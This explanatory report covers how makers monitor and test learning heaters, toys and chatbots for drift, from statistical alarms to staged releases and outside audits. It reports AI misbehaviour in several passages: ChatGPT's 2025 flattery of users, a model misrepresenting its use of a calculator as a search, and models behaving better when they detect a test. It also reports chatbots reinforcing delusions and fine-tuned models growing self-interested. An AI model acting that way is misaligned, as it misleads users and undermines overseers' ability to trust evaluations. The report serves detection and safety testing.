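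A maker can also compare outputs, which helps when a toy depends on a remote model that its supplier may replace without notice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly asks for a single fragment and records those probabilities. The researchers checked 189 connections to hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two suppliers told them that they could not share details. Any toymaker could afford the method, which costs an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the next cheapest. It detects only that the model has changed, so someone still has to find out whether the toy has become less safe.

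### Counting errors

Tests on a product's inputs can't detect concept drift, in which the right response changes but the inputs don't. For example, a baby's arrival can change how a room should be heated while the sensor readings stay the same. An error monitor counts the product's failures instead. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reviews 15 methods, most of which track a model's errors. It finds that such methods are easy to interpret, but are sensitive to random fluctuations and need labels, which record what the right response would have been.

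The classic error monitor is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total and updates it after every use:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(chance of this result at the harmful rate ÷ chance of this result at the acceptable rate))

If a product's maker accepts one failure in 100 uses and regards three in 100 as harmful, each failure adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or 1.10, to a running total. Each success adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99), or −0.020. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 10.

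Fifty-four successful uses cancel the effect of one failure on the total. At the acceptable rate, failures come about 100 uses apart, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the harmful rate, they come about 33 uses apart, and the total rises by an average of 0.013 per use. It reaches 10 after about 760 uses, including about 23 failures.

Flynn and Yoo give bounds on both kinds of error. With an alarm at 10, false alarms come on average no more than once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, uses. The average wait for a true alarm is at most about 970 uses, since the bound includes a correction for the total's random jumps. A cleverer formula would hardly help. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets out a classical theorem under which the average wait can't fall much below

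ln(average uses between false alarms) ÷ average evidence per use

For this product, that is again about 760 uses. The maker can shorten the wait only by tolerating more false alarms, collecting data from more uses, or measuring something more informative than success and failure.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, even a CUSUM designed for exactly that rise needs about 9,100 uses. The one designed for 3% would probably miss it, because its total tends to rise only when the failure rate is above about 1.8%. If a product's failure rate rose slowly from 1% to 1.7% and stayed there, that CUSUM might not raise an alarm for years. A maker that expects gradual change should therefore run several totals, each designed for a different rate.

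ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, dates from 2007 and doesn't need the two rates in advance. It keeps a window of recent results and tries the possible ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the failure rates of the two parts differ by more than

√( ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m ), with m = 1 ÷ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

it signals a change and discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. With δ at 5% and two equal parts, a rise from 1% to 3% exceeds this limit only when each part holds about 39,000 uses. A sharper version, which also uses the measured variance of the results, needs about 4,000. Both are far slower than a CUSUM that starts with the right two rates.

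Discarding old results helps a shop follow its customers' tastes, but it's risky when monitoring safety. Once ADWIN has dropped the older results, it compares new behaviour with behaviour that had already drifted. A safety monitor needs a fixed baseline, taken from the version that assessors accepted.

### Looking more than once

A 5% false alarm rate on an ordinary statistical test applies to a single run. If a maker ran such a test on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any such test, repeated long enough, will raise a false alarm about a stable model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the common industry practice of re-running a test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. This raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had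 changed.

Sequential monitors avoid this, and they are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the product fails more than 1% of the time. Each failure multiplies the stake by 3, and each success by about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the gambler gains nothing on average, since 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by c is at most 1/c. An alarm that sounds when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however often anyone looks.

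The CUSUM's two steps, 1.10 and −0.020, are the logarithms of 3 and 0.98. It differs from the gambler's method only in that the CUSUM's total restarts from zero whenever it would become negative, while the gambler's losses carry over. If the product works properly for a year at four uses a day, the stake typically shrinks to about a millionth of its starting value. If the failure rate then rises to 3%, the stake takes about 1,250 uses to reach 20, compared with 230 if the product had been faulty from the start. A CUSUM avoids this delay, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

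A conformal test martingale (a martingale is the mathematical term for a fair game) makes similar bets without needing any failure rate. In the form that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use, it works in four steps:

1. Give each new result a strangeness score. For the heater, this could be the gap between the temperature it chose and the one its owner then asked for.
2. Calculate p, the share of all results so far that are stranger than the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
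3. Multiply the stake by 1 + ε × (p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. The choice of ε may depend only on earlier results.
4. Raise the alarm when the stake reaches the limit c.

If the owner's corrections keep getting larger, each new one is the most unusual so far, so its p-value is near 0 and a bet with ε = −1 multiplies the stake by almost 1.5. Eight such corrections in a row multiply the stake by more than 20.

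The guarantee depends on the results being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their probability. Household data often break this condition because cold evenings tend to come several in a row. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor to control a program that continually corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and the like. They ran it 135 times on real data with no errors added. In theory, about 7 runs could have had a false alarm, but all 135 had at least one.

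Real data may contain some real drift, so Han and Qu also ran the whole program on artificial data with none. The monitor raised a false alarm in all 60 runs. On artificial scores that did satisfy exchangeability, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 run of 60. The adapting program apparently produced scores that depended on its own earlier corrections, and a heater that learns would do the same. Each alarm also made the program adapt faster, which at one point in the weather data made the error 12 times larger than without the monitor. A maker should therefore run any monitor on recorded data from products known to be behaving well, and count the alarms, before letting it trigger anything.

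### Harmful and harmless change

In November a heater's inputs change, because rooms are colder. An input test would raise the alarm every winter, although the heater may be working perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that a monitor should track the product's risk instead of its inputs. By risk they meant the average loss, where the loss is a score for how bad each result is, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their alarm sounds when

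lower limit on the risk in use > upper limit on the baseline risk + tolerance

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct with a stated probability, so the maker can check it every day. If baseline trials show a failure rate of at most 1.7% and the maker tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the average failure rate in use exceeds 2.7%.

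They tried this on a program that recognises handwritten digits, after blurring the images, drawing zigzags over them or shifting the digits sideways. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten points allowed, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A test on the inputs could have raised an alarm over changes that did no harm.

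The method is weak for products with a long life because it averages over all past use. If the product in the example behaved well for a year and then began failing 3% of the time, its average would take more than five years to pass 2.7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at each point in time and raise the alarm as soon as any test does.

Prinster and colleagues took another approach to harmless change. Their monitor gives more weight to past results whose inputs resemble the current ones, so in winter it would compare a heater's new results mainly with those from other cold days. A second martingale tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. If reweighting accounts for the new results, no alarm sounds. If it doesn't, the main monitor raises one. The second martingale then helps to diagnose the cause, which is probably concept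 drift if the inputs have not changed.

On data from a survey of medical spending, an unweighted martingale raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the inputs, but the weighted one did not. In three datasets, the weighted version detected harmful concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a risk-tracking method from Podkopaev and Ramdas. The researchers later found that their theory lacked a necessary condition on how new data may depend on the order of old data. They added it and reported that the experiments were still valid.

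### When nobody says that the product was wrong

Monitoring risk directly requires labels, which are seldom available for household products. Nobody records that a bedroom was too hot for the baby asleep in it, or that a toy's answer was bad for a five-year-old. Without labels, developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope rises and falls with the true failure rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, lists proxies based on a model's own uncertainty and on an auxiliary model.

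Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, used uncertainty to monitor models that keep adjusting their own parameters during use, which is the hardest case for a product that learns. Their monitor calculates a minimum error rate:

error rate now ≥ share of uncertain answers now − share of answers that were uncertain but right in the baseline

If a model is uncertain about 30% of its answers now, and 8% of its answers in the baseline were uncertain but right, at least 22% of its current answers are wrong. This holds only if uncertain but right answers have not become more common, or if the increase is no larger than the current share of confident mistakes. Some methods of adaptation make a model steadily more confident, so the researchers reset the cut-off for "uncertain" after each adjustment by running the adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled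 examples from the baseline.

The monitor raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite photographs where errors increased but stayed within the limit. When the researchers added heavy noise to images, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tried. They also made one model adapt so fast that it put every image in the same category, and the monitor detected this collapse shortly afterwards. Uncertainty failed as a proxy when the method adjusted only a model's last layer, so the team replaced it with another measure. Checking whether a proxy still works requires labels, which is the main limitation Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge.

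Another proxy is disagreement among a model's own outputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that samples several outputs from a model's last layer and measures how much they disagree. It doesn't need the original training data and is light enough to run inside a device, so a heater or toy could use it without sending recordings to anyone. However, outputs from one model may agree on the same mistake.

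For chatbots, the usual proxy is a second language model that judges the first one's answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined a judge with a few human labels:

estimated failure rate = judge's rate on the answers nobody has read + (human rate − judge's rate, on the answers people have read)

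Suppose the judge flags 2% of 10,000 answers from a toy that no person has read. People then read another 500 answers and find 15 harmful (3%), while the judge flagged 10 of them (2%). The judge's rate was one percentage point too low in this sample, so adding that point to the 2% from the unread answers gives an estimate of 3%. The human labels correct the judge's average error, and the judge's many verdicts make the estimate less noisy.

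Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. From step 200, they added questions it couldn't handle, and its risk passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500. A method using only the human labels raised it at about step 530, about 250 steps after the risk passed the limit, so the judge shortened the delay by about 30 steps. More accurate judges shortened it further.

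In a separate test on images, risk passed the limit at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm at about step 760, but Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never did. The model was not adapting, and Schirmer and colleagues had warned that their assumption is harder to satisfy in that case. Even so, a maker can't treat the lack of an alarm from a label-free monitor as evidence of safety.

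The judge can also change, because it is usually a remote model itself. If the share of bad answers suddenly rises, either the toy has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored and that the current judge scores again at regular intervals. The product can't affect these answers, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. The method identified the judge as the cause in 60 of 60 runs when Li replaced one version of the judge with another, and in 110 of 120 runs when Li gave the judge stricter instructions.

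Every proxy covers only some kinds of failure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have little or no power to detect a change that its measure isn't suited to. A toymaker that counted answers about knives and matches would not discover from that count that its talking bear had begun to flatter children.

Some products also remove the evidence of a change as they adapt. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives the example of a common method that continually adjusts a threshold to keep a model's stated uncertainty accurate. The method keeps adjusting during a harmful change, so its output doesn't reveal the change. The learning heater has the same problem if its maker uses corrections as a proxy, because the corrections stop once the heater has learned to overheat the bedroom.

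### One home and the fleet

Even with perfect labels, a single home produces little data. If a household uses the product four times a day, the 760 uses that the CUSUM needs take about half a year. A fleet of 10,000 such homes produces 40,000 uses a day, so if an update raises the failure rate to 3% in every home, a CUSUM on the pooled results detects the change in under half an hour. This assumes that people use the product evenly through the day and that the maker learns of each failure at once, which is optimistic.

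False alarms also come faster with more data. A rate of one every 22,000 uses is one in 15 years for a single home but one every 13 hours for the fleet. Raising the alarm level from 10 to 19.2 brings the fleet's rate down to one in 15 years.

| What the maker monitors | Alarm level | Average wait once the failure rate is 3% | Average time between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home | 10 | Half a year | 15 years |
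| 10,000 homes, results pooled | 10 | 27 minutes | 13 hours |
| 10,000 homes, results pooled | 19.2 | 53 minutes | 15 years |
| 10,000 homes, one monitor each | 10 | Half a year | 13 hours, counting all homes |
| 10,000 homes, one monitor each | 19.2 | One year | 15 years, counting all homes |

The higher level delays detection by 26 minutes for the pooled fleet and by another half a year per home for the separate monitors, while the fault continues. If the maker keeps the lower level, it has to investigate nearly two false alarms a day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) makes the related point that identifying which data streams have changed can take more evidence than establishing that some have.

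Pooling data makes a change across the whole fleet easy to detect, but a change in only one home remains almost undetectable. If one product in 10,000 learns something that raises its failure rate from 1% to 3%, the fleet's rate rises from 1% to 1.0002%. The pooled CUSUM's total would tend to rise only if about 41% of homes had changed like this. A maker could design another CUSUM for a fleet rate of 1.1%, which corresponds to a change in 5% of homes, and it would detect such a change in about ten days.

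Between these extremes, a maker can divide the fleet into groups, such as heaters in bedrooms or toys that speak a particular language. Li tested grouping on a mild fall in quality that affected only one topic of conversation. A single monitor for all topics never detected the fall, however many answers the expensive judge scored, but separate monitors for each topic did. Grouping works only if the maker picks the right groups beforehand, and each extra group adds false alarms or delay.

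Measuring a quantity instead of counting failures makes a single home much easier to monitor. Suppose a bedroom's temperature at night averages 20 °C and varies by about 1 °C from night to night. If the average rises to 21 °C, a CUSUM on the temperature, with its alarm at 10, takes about 20 nights to detect the change. Each night provides about 38 times as much evidence as a use that only succeeds or fails. Runs of warm weather would cause false alarms unless the maker allowed for them. To check a fixed limit such as 24 °C, the heater needs only a reliable sensor and no statistics.

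A talking toy has no such quantity to measure. If one child's conversations had changed what a toy bear says, the monitors described here would probably not detect it, and people would find out only if someone read or overheard what the bear was saying.

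## How are new versions tested before and after release?

Monitors on products in use raise an alarm only after some homes have overheated at night or some users have received bad answers. To find problems in an update earlier, a maker can run a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions, then run the new version without letting it act on its results. The maker can then release the new version to a few homes and return them to the old one if the measurements get worse.

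### The fixed test suite

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers repeat on every version. The learning heater's suite might hold 500 recorded nights of temperatures and dial turns, and a talking toy's might hold a few thousand questions from children. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running chatbots safely, recommends testing each update on a set that never changes, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that covers situations the old one lacks.

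*RADE* measures drift between two versions as the share of requests on which they choose a different outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This can reveal a change that an average hides. Suppose a toy's old version refuses 950 of 1,000 dangerous questions and the new one refuses 940. If ten refusals became answers and nothing else changed, the drift is 1%. If 60 refusals became answers and 50 answers became refusals, the drift is 11%, and someone should read the 60 new answers. The measure can't detect a toy that answers the same questions as before but now flatters the child.

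Some drift is only noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical questions to Claude models after two to four weeks, and 97.5–98.8% of the answers matched. A GPT model's answers matched only 85.6% of the time after a few days, so a drift of 10% would be normal for that model but a warning sign for the Claude models.

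Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes calibrating a test suite. The tester compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, then degrades a model by a known amount to see how small a change the suite detects. If the suite finds no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Both became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, which a single overall score would have missed. One of the models reasons step by step before answering, and its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A toy that has to reply quickly may run with little or no reasoning, so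 its maker should test it that way, whatever settings the model's supplier used.

A toymaker that rents a remote model also has to know when to run the test suite. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which run the tests automatically and block a new model until it passes. A gate is useful only if the toy can stay on the old model in the meantime. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that five of nine model suppliers documented a way to request one fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases.

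### How many trials it takes

Suppose the old version fails in a share p₁ of trials and the new one in a share p₂. The number of trials needed per version is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 trials. The last column below shows how many days 100 homes would need to complete that many trials of the new version at four uses a day each, while another 100 homes use the old version for comparison.

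| Rise in failure rate | Trials per version | Time for 100 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 155 | Half a day |
| 1% to 2% | 1,800 | 5 days |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 18,500 | 46 days |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 1.9 million | 13 years |

The real times would be longer because failures cluster in particular homes. But testing both versions on the same questions can take fewer trials. It takes the fewest when the new version fails every question the old one failed, plus some others. Five new failures, with no questions that only the old version fails, would happen by chance only one time in 32, and about 670 questions give an 80% chance of finding five.

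Neither method can find rare dangerous failures. If a toy answers 1,800 test questions without giving a harmful answer, its true rate of harmful answers could still be one in 600. At that rate, a fleet that gives a million answers a day would give more than 1,600 harmful ones. Testers therefore ask deliberately difficult questions, which make failures common enough to count but don't show how often they happen in everyday use.

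### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives the same inputs as the old one and calculates what it would do, but only the old version acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment of the method for computer networks, scores each decision as

risk difference = predicted cost of the new version's action − predicted cost of the old version's action

and advises continuing until the score is stable across different conditions. For the heater, the cost might be the number of degrees above the night-time limit. Running in thousands of real homes for a few weeks, the shadow version would meet draughty rooms and ageing sensors that nobody put in the test suite. Nobody would be at risk if it tried to heat a nursery to 30 °C.

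But the people in those homes react to the old version. In the earlier example, a user who always asks for two degrees more than the current setting moves the heater from 21 °C to 24 °C in 15 days. An update that closes a fifth of the gap each day, instead of a tenth, would reach 27 °C in that time if it controlled the heater. In a shadow run, the user still responds to the old version's cooler room, so the new version's setting reaches only 25 °C. The shadow run would show a stable difference of about one degree, although the real difference would grow every day.

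A developer can test a new version of a chatbot by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and had another model grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates.

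OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) evaluates a replay method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories the replay was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The replay's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the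 live system. Over all 20 categories, assuming that nothing would change did about as well as the replay, because many rates hardly moved.

The replay also made tests harder for a model to detect, which matters because models can behave better than usual when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it identified some standard tests almost every time.

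The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. It also simulates only one reply, so it would not show a toy's new model gradually leading a child into an unsuitable subject. Finally, it needs recorded conversations. Outsiders can use public collections, which in OpenAI's test raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but adults' chats with a general assistant are a poor substitute for a five-year-old's questions.

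### Releasing to a few homes

In a staged release, the manufacturer sends the new version to perhaps 1% of homes, then 10%, then all of them, and rolls it back if the measurements worsen. This is the first stage at which people respond to what the new version does, so it can reveal the feedback loop that the shadow run misses.

A staged release can still miss faults that are rare or slow to appear. At the fire risk imagined earlier, an update that made the learning heater ten times as likely to start a fire would raise the risk to one fire a year per 100,000 heaters. If the maker sent it to 20,000 homes for two weeks, the chance of seeing a fire would be below 1%. The maker would have to watch something more common, such as how often the thermal cut-out trips. Each stage also has to last longer than the fault takes to appear. Nest's 2015 thermostat bug took about two weeks to appear, so a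 one-week trial would have missed it.

Overlapping changes make faults harder to trace. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from the AI company Anthropic, traced complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes made in March and April 2026 to the software around the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) singled out a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The assistant was supposed to drop its old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn and became forgetful and repetitive. A test that runs without a pause would not trigger that bug.

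Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the first reports of worse answers, in August, were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. Manufacturers can make such faults easier to find by keeping a random group of homes on the old version until the release is over, and by changing one thing at a time.

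Limited release can also expose problems before more people use a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first released only to some of its staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring of whole task histories, and then restored limited access.

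Rolling back the software may not undo what the product learned while the new version was running. If the new version changed a bedroom's stored temperature setting to 27 °C, the old version will also heat the room to 27 °C. The maker needs to save each home's settings before the update and restore them when it rolls back the software.

### Why testing missed the flattering ChatGPT

The April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users had been through most of this testing. OpenAI ran its stored test sets, had experts talk to the model, ran safety tests, and tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people.

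The stored tests generally showed good results, including those of the model's behaviour, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. No test used in release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. Some of the experts said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the new version.

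The tests were probably large enough. If flattery had risen from 10% of answers to 20%, 155 questions per version would have been enough to show it, if testers had measured it. A larger user trial would have made matters worse, because people tend to approve of flattery and more participants would have made the favourable result look more certain. Steven Adler, who once led safety testing at OpenAI, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but asked what they would have shown.

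OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would let behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, block a release even when the user trial looked good and the only evidence was an expert's impression. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises concern the company's own procedures, so outsiders can do little to check whether it keeps them.

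Since then, OpenAI has described a check it runs after release. AI judges search past conversations for moments when the user's mood worsened and look for anything ChatGPT did wrong. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the company's rules for the model in these conversations. The check seems badly suited to catching flattery, because a flattered user is usually pleased.

### A test from outside: GPT-4 and the prime numbers

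People outside a company can run a regression suite too, and one such test made version drift widely known. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same mathematics problems, sensitive questions, programming tasks and visual puzzles.

When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. On tests more relevant to safety, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and a well-known trick for getting around its refusals worked 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 became slightly more likely to answer the sensitive questions when asked without the trick, going from 2% to 8%.

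Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's lower score on a prime number test, which many people took as proof of decline, showed a change in behaviour rather than capability. A model's capability comes from a long and expensive first round of training. Its behaviour comes largely from later adjustments, which developers make often and which can bring out or suppress an ability without removing it. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. Both versions were mostly guessing, and only their usual guess had changed. The fall in programming scores also reflected a change in behaviour. The June version put extra marks around its code that stopped it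 from running unedited, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test and found that GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The March score is higher, so Chen's team did not quite agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about that version. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which are easy to spot. James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

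The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, but it is less reassuring to someone who builds a product on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a change in behaviour can break an application even if the model keeps the ability. For example, a toy could give a child a harmful answer even though its model is still able to refuse.

### Audits since 2025

Later audits have looked more directly at safety. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers warning that the model was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Because the 2022 figure comes from only one model, a comparison within one product is stronger evidence. The researchers also showed mammograms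 to the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and the warning appeared in 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% of answers, respectively.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of their answers that repeated false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, on a slightly different list of chatbots.

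The largest reversal occurred in a model whose name had not changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. It ran the same prompts in August and October 2025 on the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI offers to developers. In August, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as frequent as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed.

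The ChatGPT app also behaved differently from the developers' version, referring users to help 40 times as often with GPT-4o. Toys connect through the developers' version, so a good test result for the app doesn't show that a teddy bear using the same model is safe.

Tests can show drift that isn't real. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeated the same questions to several chatbots for 25 days before the November 2026 US elections. Their scores changed, but much of the change appeared after a single day, probably because the questions were in a different order. After 25 days, most of the chatbots' scores were still closer to their own earlier ones than to another chatbot's on the same day.

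Outside auditors often can't tell which version they have tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven suppliers with both a chatbot and a developers' service disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. None of the nine suppliers in the study gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. Six had terms of service that restrict comparative testing or could be read that way.

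### Testing a product that is no longer new

Most of these tests start with an empty memory. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, and they say they could not test the effects of memory or repeated sessions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes using simulated customers to test new versions of a customer-service agent. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed several faults, but the simulation replaced any tool that stores information, so it did not test what builds up over time.

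Researchers have begun to study longer use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had AI models play the user in long conversations with three other models, and used those three models' internal activity to measure how far they drifted from their usual assistant character. All three drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 models the record of a long programming session and found that the character of most of them changed markedly. Condensing the old conversation into a summary did not reliably reverse the change. The record came from a Claude model, so the test shows how the other models continue another model's conversation, and they may change differently in their own.

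*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the nearest thing to an ageing test with real people, a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. A test on the first day would have found a more attentive chatbot. The study had no comparison group without memory, so the change could also have come from what people chose to talk about over time.

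A maker could age its products on purpose:

1. Write synthetic histories, such as a year of requests from a household that likes heat, or six months of talk from a child who is lonely, or from two siblings of different ages.
2. Feed each history to a copy of the product.
3. Save the product's memory and learned settings at several ages, for example after a day, a month and a year.
4. Run the same test suite on each saved copy and on a new unit, and compare the failure rates.

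Testing on saved copies keeps a test conversation from entering the product's memory and altering the next result. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested their simulated office assistants this way.

The learning heater has only 24 stored numbers to update, so a computer can simulate thousands of households for a year in minutes, including those where the user always wants two degrees more or the sensor reads two degrees low. For a toy, testing time depends on the length of the conversation. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in half-hour conversations takes about 900 hours of talk for each combination of history and age. Software can run many conversations at once, but a single plush bear on a laboratory bench would need 37 days, running nonstop.

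Synthetic usage histories contain only what their writers thought of, so a maker could check them against used units that families have agreed to return. Those units would show what real households do to a product in a year.

Some published tests partly cover how products behave after extended use. Chatbot makers report results for long conversations, and PIRG's testers have talked to toys for up to an hour and gone back to one a month later. But no published test of a household device or toy is known to simulate months of use and then repeat the safety tests.

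## Where should the threshold be set, and what should happen when it is crossed?

A monitor or a test suite produces a number, such as the share of nights on which a heater overheated a bedroom. The threshold is the value at which somebody has to act. The maker should decide on the threshold, and what to do when it is crossed, before the product changes, because once an update is in people's homes it is tempting to wait for more data.

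### Four kinds of threshold

The example figures here are invented. They assume that assessors accepted the learning heater when it overheated four bedrooms in every million heater-nights.

| Threshold | Example for the heater | Where it fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Never above 24 °C in a bedroom at night | A sensor measures the hazard itself | Harm without a physical unit, such as bad advice |
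| Failure-rate ceiling | At most ten overheated bedrooms per million heater-nights | Failures happen by chance, and the fleet is large enough to count them | A fault in a few homes |
| Step limit | No update may add more than one per million | Deciding whether to release an update | Slow decline over many updates |
| Total-change limit | Never more than three per million above the accepted version | Long-lived products, and behaviour with no natural scale | Faults that the accepted version already had |

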